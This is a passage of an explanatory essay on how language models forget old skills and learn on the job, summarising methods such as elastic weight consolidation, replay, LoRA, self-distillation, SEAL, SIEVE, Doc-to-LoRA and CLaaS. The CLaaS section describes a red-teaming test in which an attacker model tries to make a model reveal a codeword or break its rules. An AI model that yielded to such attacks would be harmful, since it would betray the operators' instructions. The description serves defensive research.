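The method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues based on the mouse experiments is elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the new loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how strongly the network's answers on the old task depend on that weight. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

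Near the best setting for the old task, Fᵢ equals the second derivative of the old loss. For the iron loss of 2(w − 1)² this is 4, so with λ = 1 the penalty is ½ × 4 × (w − 1)², which is exactly the old loss. Training now minimises

2(w − 1)² + 0.5(w − 3)².

The derivative, 4(w − 1) + (w − 3), is zero at w = 1.4. At that weight, the iron loss is 0.32 instead of 8, but the aluminium loss has fallen only from 2 to 1.28. This is the conflict between stability and plasticity, because a network with a single weight can preserve the old skill only by learning less of the new one.

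A network with more weights may avoid the conflict. Suppose a second weight v, which starts at 0, affects only the answers about aluminium, so that the aluminium loss is 0.5(w + v − 3)². Both losses are then zero at w = 1 and v = 2. Ordinary training does not reach this solution because it moves both weights equally and stops at w = 2 and v = 1, where the aluminium loss is zero but the iron loss is 2. Elastic weight consolidation does reach it, because v has no effect on iron and so has no spring. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect large networks to have many such solutions, so much of their forgetting may be avoidable.

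They tested the method on handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in its own fixed way, and the network learned the tasks one after another. Ordinary training destroyed the earlier skills, and equally stiff springs on all the weights left too little freedom to learn new ones. When each spring's stiffness matched its weight's importance, the network learned new tasks and kept the old ones. A replication with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), also found much less forgetting, though learning was slightly less efficient.

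A harder test used ten Atari games, which a network practised in turn. Human-level play in all ten would earn a total of 10. Without protection, the total stayed below 1 because the network could never play more than one game at a time. With protection, it learned several but still did worse than ten separate networks. The method also underestimated how much some weights mattered. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues changed the weights in ways that should have had no effect according to its estimates, the score fell.

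### Mixing old examples with new ones

A more direct remedy is replay, where the developer mixes old examples into the new training material. Training then lowers the old loss itself rather than an estimate of it. If half of the examples are about iron, the one-weight network settles at 1.4 again. The two-weight network would eventually reach w = 1 and v = 2 even if only 1% of the examples were about iron, because no other setting makes both losses zero. A little replay may therefore be enough when the network has spare capacity.

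Experiments with language models support this. According to Hou and colleagues, Ibrahim and others continued pretraining models with 405 million and 10 billion weights on new text, raising the learning rate again at the start and mixing in a small share of the original text. The models then performed almost as well as before on the original kind of text. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that replay combined with a penalty for changing the model's answers also largely eliminated forgetting in fine-tuning.

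Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay becomes harder as a model gains experience, because the model has to rehearse a growing amount of material. Models also go through several stages of training, so the developer has to preserve a model's ability to follow instructions as well as its general knowledge. A company that adapts somebody else's model may not have the original training data, and privacy rules may stop it from keeping its own.

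### Putting new knowledge in separate weights

Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of new ones. The most popular form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W. The developer freezes W and adds the product of two narrow tables, so that the layer uses

W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and says that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

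Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while the adapter is in place it affects every answer, including those on subjects it wasn't trained on. An adapter trained on aluminium can therefore worsen answers about iron without changing the original weights. A company could train one adapter per subject, but the software would then have to choose the right one for each question.

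Lin and colleagues tried to confine each change to the few weights that store a particular fact. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one layer with a million memory slots, of which the model consults only a few for each token. When a new fact arrives, the program counts how often the text uses each slot and gives slot i the score

[c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)],

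where c(i) is the number of times the new text uses the slot, N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use it. N was 1,000. A slot that appears in 999 of the batches gets a logarithm of about 0.001, while one that appears in 9 gets about 4.6. The program changes only the highest-scoring slots, which the new fact uses heavily and other text rarely does.

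In the main test, Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time and each in many paraphrases, then measured how well it still answered a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with the sparse method, which updated 500 slots per step. With the sparse method, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as it did with the other two.

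The 71% loss depends partly on how aggressively the adapter was trained. In the paper's appendix, gentler LoRA training raised the trivia score from about 0.36 to 0.58 and lowered the general score from about 0.14 to 0.09, a loss of roughly a third. The sparse method still had the better trade-off, since it scored above 0.7 on the trivia.

All of these tests concerned facts, which an external memory can also store. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave learning to program better from experience as a goal for later work. It's unclear whether the habit of questioning a round number in a specification would fit into a few hundred memory slots. Their model also had these slots from the start of pretraining, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to existing models and again finds rapid learning with little forgetting, though the balance between learning and retention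 depended on the task.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight model with different settings to find the best combinations of new and old skills that each method could reach. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of older abilities, while supervised fine-tuning achieved similar gains only by weakening them.

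Their explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities p is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)].

*RL's Razor* finds that the more a model's answers on the new task diverge from its original ones, the more it forgets. Suppose a model originally gives a 3-millimetre wall a probability of 0.6 and a 4-millimetre wall 0.4. If training changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.02, and if it changes them to 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is 1.14. Divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models tested and 96% in a small image network. In the image network, changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, even when each change was scaled by the weight's importance, as in elastic weight consolidation.

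The image network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Supervised fine-tuning pushed it towards one arbitrary choice of labels, while reinforcement learning let it keep the correct labels it was already most likely to give. But when the researchers picked the correct labels closest to its existing answers, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from keeping the network close to its original behaviour. It tends to do this because it can strengthen only answers that the model already gives sometimes.

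Other experiments show the same general pattern. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning across several models and tasks. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found negligible loss of instruction-following after reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind older skills in one small model, but the model also learned the new task more slowly.

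Reinforcement learning can still cause serious forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in models that take both images and text. The researchers suspected that earlier tests were too easy, because one used datasets two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. They trained models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With standard reinforcement learning, the models lost earlier skills. A common penalty on KL divergence did not prevent this and slowed the learning of new tasks.

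Luo and colleagues blame the penalty's failure on where it measures the change. It compares answers on the new task, but a model's answers about aluminium may change little while its answers about iron change a lot. They prove that the loss of an old skill is at most

B √(H × D / 2),

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. The guarantee is loose. With answers of up to 500 tokens and a divergence of only 0.001, it still allows a success rate to fall by 50 percentage points. Measuring D also requires old examples, so their practical method marks the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises moving them again. This is close to elastic weight consolidation, with a cheaper estimate of importance, and it reduced forgetting in their tests.

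### Learning from an example in the model's own words

Many jobs supply examples of good work but no automatic score. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, devised a way to train a model on such examples while keeping it close to its own behaviour. The model first answers a question without help. A second copy, the teacher, sees the same question with an expert's answer and calculates the probability it would have given each possible token at every point in the first copy's answer. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights follow the first copy's with a delay, which keeps the training stable.

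The method depends on in-context learning. On the tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of the examples on its own and all of them when shown the expert's answer. Showing it the answers also changed its behaviour only about half as much, measured by KL divergence, as supervised fine-tuning on the same answers did.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on each of three skills and measured its average score on six tests of older abilities. The average was 65.5 before training.

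| New skill | New skill, before | New skill, supervised | New skill, self-distillation | Older abilities, supervised | Older abilities, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

After supervised fine-tuning on chemistry, the score for following instructions fell the most, from 74.3 to 35.3. With self-distillation it still fell, but only to 66.8. In another experiment, one model learned all three skills in turn. It kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined once training moved on to the next.

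Self-distillation takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and needs a model that learns well from examples. On chemistry, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. The trained model sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the method treats the teacher's answer as the complete solution, and so prioritizes learning new material at each step.

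### How much of the loss comes from the training settings

Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new skill. Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) that this exaggerates forgetting, because the most aggressive settings often score only slightly higher on the new skill. When they repeated the tool-use experiment with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning scored 1.03 points lower on the new skill (one question out of 97) but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities.

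Similarly, in the one-weight network, the last bit of improvement on aluminium causes much of the damage to performance on iron. Gentle settings also worked when Joshi and colleagues taught a model chemistry and then tool use. Supervised fine-tuning preserved the chemistry about as well as self-distillation did. In a test from *Retaining by Doing*, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss of older abilities.

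These results weaken the claim that a model must learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting. They do less to weaken the comparison in *RL's Razor*, which already covered dozens of settings. Self-distillation was also less sensitive to the choice of settings, though poor ones could still make it forget a great deal. To tune for retention, a company has to test the model's older abilities, and it can only test the ones it thinks of.

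Some apparent forgetting is also reversible. According to Hou and colleagues, Zheng and others found that a model may stop applying its knowledge to a task while still retaining that knowledge. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this.

### Whether larger models forget more

A larger network has more room for solutions that preserve old skills, but experimental results conflict on whether it forgets less. According to Hou and colleagues, Yun Luo and others found that forgetting grew with size among models of 1 to 7 billion weights. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* also found more forgetting in larger models, though it notes that the opposite seems to hold for continued pretraining on large datasets.

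In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), by contrast, larger models consistently kept more of their skill in languages outside the new training data, and more training data caused more forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) compared many abilities and found no consistent relationship between forgetting and model size, although smaller models did lose more of their ability to handle citations. It concludes that the training objective, the data and the ability in question matter more than size. Training settings may also explain some of the disagreement, because a learning rate that causes little forgetting in one size of model may cause much more in another. A company therefore can't count on a bigger model to prevent forgetting.

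### When the old rule should go

Sometimes a model should discard old knowledge. If the foundry replaces its furnace and can now cast 3-millimetre walls reliably, a model trained on years of its records should stop giving 4 millimetres as the minimum wall thickness.

Elastic weight consolidation would resist the change. Fisher information measures how much the old answers depended on a weight, not whether they are still true, so a weight that holds an outdated rule may have one of the strongest penalties against changing it. Suppose that in the one-weight network the old rule, w = 1, has become false and w = 3 is now correct. Training would still move the weight only to 1.4. Reducing λ to 0.1 would let it reach 2.43, but would also weaken the penalty on every other weight, including those that hold knowledge worth keeping.

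Replay gives the developer more control, because they can remove the examples that teach the old rule. However, the rule may appear in thousands of documents, often only by implication, and the model will relearn it from any that remain. Sparse memory fine-tuning avoids updating slots that other text uses often, so a widely used rule could survive alongside its replacement. An adapter leaves the old rule in the original weights, which is useful if the handbook's figure is wrong at only one foundry, but is a poor way to correct an error that affects everyone.

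Self-distillation trains the model towards the output it generates with the expert's answer in its context window. If the model uses the correction, training can store the new answer in the weights, but if it repeats the old figure, training will reinforce that figure.

Tests of forgetting that use fixed questions and answers penalize a model for dropping an outdated fact as well as for losing a valid one. Hou and colleagues mention research with a better goal, which is to update outdated facts while preserving those that don't change over time. A method can pursue that goal only if someone, or the model itself, has first identified which facts are outdated.

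## Turning work experience into weight updates

Even a training method that erased nothing of value would need training data. A day's work produces drawings, messages, test results and complaints, and somebody has to turn them into training examples before they can change a model's weights.

### From a complaint to a changed model

Suppose a company wants its model to learn from the customer whose sealed box overheated because it hung flat on a wall. The company's software first has to record the order, the design, the complaint and how the box was mounted. The customer mentioned the wall only in passing, so a log of orders and outcomes would omit the cause. The record should also include boxes that gave no trouble, because they show when the lesson applies.

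Next, a person or a program decides what to learn from the episode. The designer concluded that she needed to narrow her rule by sizing the box for the average load and counting only the faces that air can reach.

One sentence makes a poor training set, so the software has to write examples of the rule in use. One might describe a box of 250 × 250 × 100 millimetres on a wall and ask how much heat it sheds when the air inside is 15 kelvins warmer than the air outside. Its six faces have an area of 0.225 square metres, of which the back makes up 0.0625, so the answer is

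8 × 0.1625 × 15 = 19.5 watts.

Other examples should show where the correction stops, such as a box on brackets, whose back face still sheds heat.

A training program then changes the weights or adds an adapter, and the company tests the result on questions that were not among the examples. The model should still answer 43 watts for the original free-standing box. A box lying on its back on a thick rubber mat is a better test. If the model subtracts the covered face, it has learned the reason for the rule, but if it answers 43 watts, it may have learned only to respond to the word "wall". The company also checks that the model has kept its older abilities, then releases the new version or goes back to the old one.

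### What one complaint cannot teach

Deciding what the episode taught is the hardest of these steps. Suppose the customer measured a temperature rise of 20.8 kelvins. An average load of 35 watts and five working faces would produce it:

35 / (8 × 0.21) ≈ 20.8.

So would an average load of 45 watts and six working faces:

45 / (8 × 0.27) ≈ 20.8.

If the equipment really averages 45 watts, the wall made no difference, and the lesson is to distrust this customer's figures. The designer can check by asking for a power measurement, but software that reads the record afterwards can check only if someone took one.

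Suppose the software assigns the wall explanation a 70% probability and writes 1,000 examples based on it. Training rewards a model for matching its examples, and these all agree, so the model ends up almost certain. The software could instead write 700 examples for the wall and 300 for the load. The model would then preserve the 70% probability, but the uncertainty would show up as a different answer for three customers in ten. In both cases, the 1,000 examples contain only the evidence from one box. A better example might show the designer asking for a power measurement, but the software would have to detect its own uncertainty to write it.

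More cases would help, but a company that sells five wall-mounted boxes a year needs four years to collect twenty. Developers therefore have good reason to look for methods that let a model learn more from each case.

### Training data that the model writes for itself

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had models write their own training examples. Their method, SEAL, gives a model a short passage and asks it to list the passage's implications. A program trains an adapter on the passage and the list, then tests the adapted model with questions about the passage without showing it the text.

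The model also learned to write more useful lists. For each of 50 passages, it wrote five lists, and the program trained a separate copy of the model on each. The list whose copy answered the questions best became an example for the model to imitate. Two rounds produced most of the improvement.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, had an accuracy of 32.7% without the passage. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own lists to the training data raised it to 39.7%, and to 47.0% once the model had learned to write better ones. Using lists from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, instead raised it to 46.3%. A model trained on a foundry's raw logs might therefore learn almost nothing from them.

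These questions test recall. In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It chose how to make more examples, for instance by rotating or flipping the original ones, and how long and how fast to train on them. After practice in making these choices, 72.5% of its attempts led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. This is closer to learning a skill, but there were only eight test puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected only puzzles that the model could solve with settings chosen by people.

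SEAL makes a lasting change, although the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. It is also slow to train because testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds. The 250 lists in a round take two to three hours if tested one after another.

The method needs ready-made questions with known answers, and a complaint about a box doesn't come with any. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could also write the questions while it still has the text in view. But if the model had misread the complaint, its questions would probably contain the same misreading, and the program would reward the lists that best taught that misreading.

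*Self-Adapting Language Models* describes the model as directing its own adaptation. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), shows how limited this control is. In principle, a model could write any program for changing itself, including one that collected new data or altered the software around it. In both studies, the model could choose only the training data and some settings. The researchers fixed the procedure for updating the weights and chose the passages, which the model never had reason to doubt.

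### Turning written rules into weights

The lesson of the wall-mounted box is a rule, and a model, like Ryle's chess player, may be able to recite a rule without applying it. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) tested whether training can teach a model to apply rules that people have already written.

The method needs the rules and three sample questions, which mainly show the format. A model splits the text into separate rules and picks a few that could apply together. It writes a new question they apply to, then goes through the whole list and marks every rule needed to answer it. The model answers the question with only those rules in its context. Training then moves the probabilities of a copy with no rules in its context towards those of the model with the rules.

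In the main test, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, had to calculate the price of a shopping basket to the cent under 30 discount rules. For example, a senior citizen who spends at least $50 gets 15% off the total, and anyone who spends at least $200 gets 10% off, but a customer who qualifies for both gets only the larger discount. After training on about 8,000 generated questions, the model got 36% right without the rules in its prompt. After training on only the three sample questions, it got 3% right.

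The trained model did better than the original model with all 30 rules in its prompt, by about 38% in relative terms. One reason may be that the answers it trained on came from a model with only the relevant rules in its prompt. When Asawa and colleagues generated the training answers with all 30 rules in the prompt, accuracy was 30% instead of 36%. A third version also had all the rules in the prompt, but took its questions from the program that generated the test. It reached 27%, compared with 34% for SIEVE with the same number of examples.

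Marking the relevant rules would also work for the sealed box, because the model would see many boxes that don't need the correction for a covered face. It could then learn when the rule applies as well as what it requires.

Two longer texts were harder. The first was 20,000 tokens of rules about basketball trades, and the trained model roughly matched the original model with the rules in its prompt. The second was a 50,000-token grammar and phrasebook for Kalamang, a language with very few other written resources. Training raised the translation score from 15.9 to 24.5. The paper is inconsistent about whether this matched the model with the book in its prompt or fell short of it.

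The method also needs a model that can already use the rules. Llama 3.1 8B got only 4.5% of the shopping baskets right with all the rules in its prompt, and 3.4% after training. A company could not use this training to fix a model's poor reasoning about heat.

SIEVE changes the weights permanently, and its tests measure decisions more than recall. But the decisions follow from rules that somebody had stated correctly, and Asawa and colleagues did not test SIEVE on comments about the model's own work. Since it trains the model on whatever text it receives, it would also teach a mistaken conclusion about the wall thousands of times.

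*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method that does start from the model's own answers. The researchers collect answers together with written comments on them, such as praise for code that is correct and compact. They then look for the answers that would probably have earned praise. If x is the task, o an answer and c⁺ a favourable comment, the method aims at

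P(o | x, c⁺) ∝ P(o | x) × P(c⁺ | x, o),

which is the model's original probability for the answer multiplied by the chance that the answer earns praise. Suppose a model proposes a 3-millimetre wall 60% of the time and a 4-millimetre wall 40% of the time, and the foundry engineer would approve 10% of the first proposals and 90% of the second. The target probability for 4 millimetres is then

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

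Like reinforcement learning, the method can't strengthen an answer that the model never gives. If the model never proposes brackets for a wall-mounted box, someone would first have to put the idea into its context window or training data.

### An adapter in under a second

SEAL and SIEVE need a new round of training for every new text. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) do most of the training in advance. They train a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs weights. The hypernetwork reads a document through the unchanged language model and produces a LoRA adapter. With the adapter attached, the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the context window.

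The researchers train the hypernetwork on a very large set of documents, each with several questions. They compare the answers of a model that can see the document with those of a model that has only the adapter, and adjust the hypernetwork to reduce the difference. After training, the hypernetwork can turn a new document into an adapter in a single pass.

The main tests used the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. On questions about short passages, the model with an adapter scored 82.5% of what it scored with the passage in its prompt. The hypernetwork made each adapter in less than a second, while ordinary training on generated questions took more than 100 seconds and scored lower. On a sample of 100 passages, ten minutes of ordinary training per passage reached only 65% of the score with the passage in the prompt, compared with 87% for the hypernetwork.

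The method can also handle texts much longer than those it trained on. In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in filler text. The hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet the model found the number almost every time in texts of up to about 40,000 tokens.

Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes Doc-to-LoRA and a related method, Text-to-LoRA, for adapting a model to new tasks. Most of the tests in *Doc-to-LoRA* measure recall, although some require arithmetic on a passage or reasoning from background information in it. A foundry could use Doc-to-LoRA to load its process records into a model in a moment, but the tests don't show whether the model would then make better design decisions.

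An adapter lasts as long as the company keeps the file. The hypernetwork doesn't evaluate the document, so it would produce an adapter from an outdated handbook just as quickly. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that their network builds adapters as if every later question will concern the document. An adapter made from the foundry's records might therefore bias the model's answers towards casting when an engineer asks about something else.

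### Learning while reading

A model could also keep training on its context as it reads. This is called test-time training, because it happens while the model is in use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built models of up to 3 billion weights that do this. Their attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. To retain something of the earlier text, the model tries to predict each token as it reads, and after every 1,000 tokens it updates some of its weights:

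Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the loss on batch i).

A text of 128,000 tokens therefore causes about 128 small updates. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers change, and the researchers add fixed weights beside them to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

Models with ordinary starting weights gain little from such updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore let the model update itself while reading each training text, as it would in use, and then adjust the starting weights to minimise the loss after those updates. In a small preliminary experiment, this training nearly closed the gap to full attention, while updates without it hardly helped.

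At 128,000 tokens, the 3-billion-weight model predicted text from books slightly better than a model with full attention, and processed it 2.7 times as fast. Much of the advantage in prediction comes from early tokens, and some of it appears before the first update, so not all of it is due to learning from the text. A model with the same limited attention but no updates fell further behind as texts grew longer, which is better evidence of learning.

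The updates were almost useless for recalling exact details. When the researchers hid a key in 128,000 tokens of text, the model with full attention found it 99% of the time and the self-updating model 6% of the time. In 64,000 tokens, the self-updating model found it 13% of the time. These rates are close to the share of each text that fits in its 8,000-token window, 6.25% and 12.5%, so the model evidently found the key when it was still in the window and hardly ever otherwise.

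Tandon and colleagues consider this a natural result of compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant. But an engineer may need those details, such as the remark in March about damp sand or the passing mention of a wall. A surprising sentence causes a larger update than a predictable one, but a false measurement can be as surprising as a true one. The researchers suggest that a model could train on its own filtered or rephrased version of the text, so that it could leave out claims it rates as doubtful.

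The change lasts for only one document, since the model starts each new one from the same weights. A company could keep the changed weights, and Tandon and colleagues cite research on a robot arm that improved much more when its weights were not reset. But the company would also keep the mistakes and confidential figures in the documents.

### Fast and slow weights

Test-time training divides a model into weights that change while it reads and weights that stay fixed. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes weights that change at a range of speeds. It describes an ordinary language model as having only the two extremes, with attention that responds to every new token and long-term knowledge held in weights that never change after training.

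Behrouz and colleagues propose a memory system in which some parts update often and others rarely. The fast parts adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while the slow parts hold more lasting knowledge. A fast part may recover some of what it forgets from a slower one. The researchers combined this memory with a network that learns how to update itself, and called the result Hope. They tested it on tasks that include learning a new language and answering questions about a new collection of texts, and describe the results as promising.

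Hope's design has no sharp boundary between training and use, so whether its changes outlast a session depends on which parts the operator preserves. The design also gives a model a crude way to assess evidence, because a remark that recurs for months will reach the slow parts, while a joke or a passing error probably won't.

An invented schedule shows how this would treat the wall-mounted box. At 27,000 tokens a day, a part that updates every 1,000 tokens changes 27 times a day, one that updates every 100,000 changes about every four working days, and one that updates every 3.4 million changes once in six months. A 500-token complaint would be about 0.015% of the text behind that slowest update. The case matters because it is rare and costly, but a schedule based only on time gives it no more weight than 500 tokens of small talk. Meanwhile, a bad habit that everyone in the office shares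 would pass the test of recurring often.

### Learning from graded work

The previous methods all learn from text that somebody supplies. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for continual learning as a service, presents a research prototype that learns from the model's own successes and failures on the job. The prototype stores each of the model's replies with a grade and a comment. A second processor trains an adapter on these records while the model keeps working, and each new version of the adapter goes into use immediately.

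In the test, Qwen3-8B received a set of rules, such as answering in formal English and never revealing a codeword. Another model tried to make it break them. This second model could send up to three messages per scenario and changed its approach after each failed attempt. A program checked every reply. There were 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and Qwen3-8B went through each scenario only once, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning.

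The most successful training method resembles the self-distillation of Shenfeld and colleagues, except that the teacher copy receives a comment on the model's reply instead of an expert's answer. The table compares this method with training on grades alone and with keeping the comments in the context window. The scores are averages over nine runs.

| How the model learned | Rules kept on groups it had not yet met | Final score on all groups | Drop on earlier groups |
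|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Comments in the context window | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| Training on grades, simple method | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| Training on grades, with a second network to predict them | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation from grades and comments | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

The 75.2% includes scenarios the model had trained on, so the 61.2% is a fairer measure of transfer. It is still more than twice the model's score with comments in its context window. The model reached 61.2% with at most 300 graded replies, while Yin and colleagues' mathematics training used about 61,000 attempts.

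Reusing each record made this possible. With self-distillation, the final score was 45.3% when the software discarded each record after one update and 75.2% when it kept each record for up to 50. The simple method scored highest when the limit was 25 updates and collapsed when it was 50, because the model had changed too much since it wrote the old replies. The procedure includes no test before release, so a live product with the wrong setting could have put the collapsed model into use.

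The comparison with the context window is less decisive than it looks. The unchanged model received up to 20,000 tokens of raw comments, including the attackers' messages, and did slightly worse than with no comments. Fallah and colleagues did not test short lessons written by the model from its experience, the kind that improved the banking agents of Tablan and colleagues. The task was also unusual in having one general lesson, whereas a designer's mistakes rarely have so much in common. After every failure, the comment told the model that the message was an attack and that the model's instructions took priority, which is good advice in all 100 scenarios.

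CLaaS comes closest to learning a job, because it makes lasting changes and the test measures what the model does. But a program written by people determines what counts as success, and it returns a result within seconds. A training step takes 5 to 10 seconds, so 50 updates in a row take less than ten minutes. If a customer complained about a sealed box six months later, the software would already have discarded the record of the box's design. The company would need a separate archive to match the complaint to the design.

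### Retraining a product on its users

Products can make up for the shortage of examples by combining feedback from many users. Cursor Tab, Patel's example of a model that keeps training while in use, can draw on programmers' responses to more than 400 million requests a day.

Suppose users accept 30% of one version's suggestions and 31% of a better version's. With n suggestions from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.65/√n. The true difference of 0.01 is twice the standard error when n is about 17,000, or 34,000 suggestions in all. At 400 million requests a day, these would arrive in about seven seconds if every request produced a suggestion. The engineer who designs 50 housings in ten years would never collect that many examples.

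With so many users, the company also has less need to investigate individual cases. If one programmer rejects a good suggestion because the phone rang, thousands of other decisions outweigh that rejection. Averaging solves the problem of ambiguous evidence only if the same question keeps coming up, and questions about the wall-mounted box do not come up often enough.

Acceptance is also a quick and rather shallow signal. A programmer may accept an edit that contains a hidden error, and the training program counts it as a success. If the error causes a failure months later, nobody reports it to the service that suggested the edit. An engineering product trained on accepted drawings would have the same weakness, because an engineer may approve a drawing months before anyone learns whether the part works.

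### Who judges the lesson

The fourth premise of the argument concerns assessing new evidence, discarding rules that turn out wrong, and retaining the resulting changes. The methods differ most in how they handle the first two.

| Method | Who or what assesses the evidence | What happens to old lessons | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | People choose the passages and supply the questions | They fade, whether right or wrong | Beyond the session |
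| SIEVE | People write the rules, and the model decides where each applies | People would have to remove a rule and train again | Beyond the session |
| Doc-to-LoRA | People choose the document | People can delete the adapter | As long as the adapter is attached |
| Test-time training | Nobody, though surprising text has more effect | All of them go when the document ends | Until the document ends |
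| Hope | Nobody, though recurring material lasts longer | The fast parts lose them first | Longest in the slow parts |
| CLaaS | A program that people wrote | Behaviour that fails becomes rarer, and old records expire | Beyond the session |
| Cursor Tab | Its users, by accepting or rejecting edits | Unpopular suggestions become rarer | Until later training changes it |

Researchers have therefore gone furthest in automating the step of keeping a change. CLaaS and Cursor Tab also discard behaviour that leads to bad results, but only where someone or something grades the result soon afterwards. CLaaS removes old records because of their age, even though a complaint from last year may be more accurate than one from this morning.

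A model could take on more of the assessment if its training examples covered the whole investigation, not only its conclusion. For the box, an example could show the model reading the complaint, listing the load and the wall as possible causes, requesting a power measurement, and only then revising the rule. A simulator could generate thousands of such cases, varying the cause among the wall, the load and a badly placed thermometer. The grader would have the true cause of each case, so it could reward the model for requesting the measurement that distinguishes between the possible causes. People wouldn't need to collect a thousand real complaints, but they would still have to decide which causes the simulator can produce.

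## Whether on-the-job learning must change the weights

Training a model on its own work is slow to check and easy to get wrong, so a company will want to know whether such training is necessary. The fourth premise fails if notes and long context windows can improve later work just as much, even if nobody perfects a method like SEAL or CLaaS. But if notes and context windows help less than training does, a model with fixed weights will eventually stop improving in every job, however carefully it keeps its notes.

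### What notes may never hold

Patel's best-known argument for changing the weights uses the example of learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into one, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who has also never played. Nobody will play Charlie Parker at the first attempt, however long the instructions grow. He returned to the example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* in August 2026 and concluded that AI systems can't do whole jobs as well as people if they carry only text files from one session to the next.

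The saxophone analogy is weak for the facts and rules that settled most of the conflicts in the Waterloo interviews, because playing the saxophone is what Collins calls somatic knowledge. The analogy is stronger for recognition. An inspector may be able to tell from an X-ray image that a casting will leak without being able to explain how she can tell, so she can't record the skill in a note.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The whole system would then have learned to play, even though the language model had not. Similarly, a foundry's agent could train a small network on a few thousand X-ray images and use it as a tool. The training would change the small network's weights but not the language model's.

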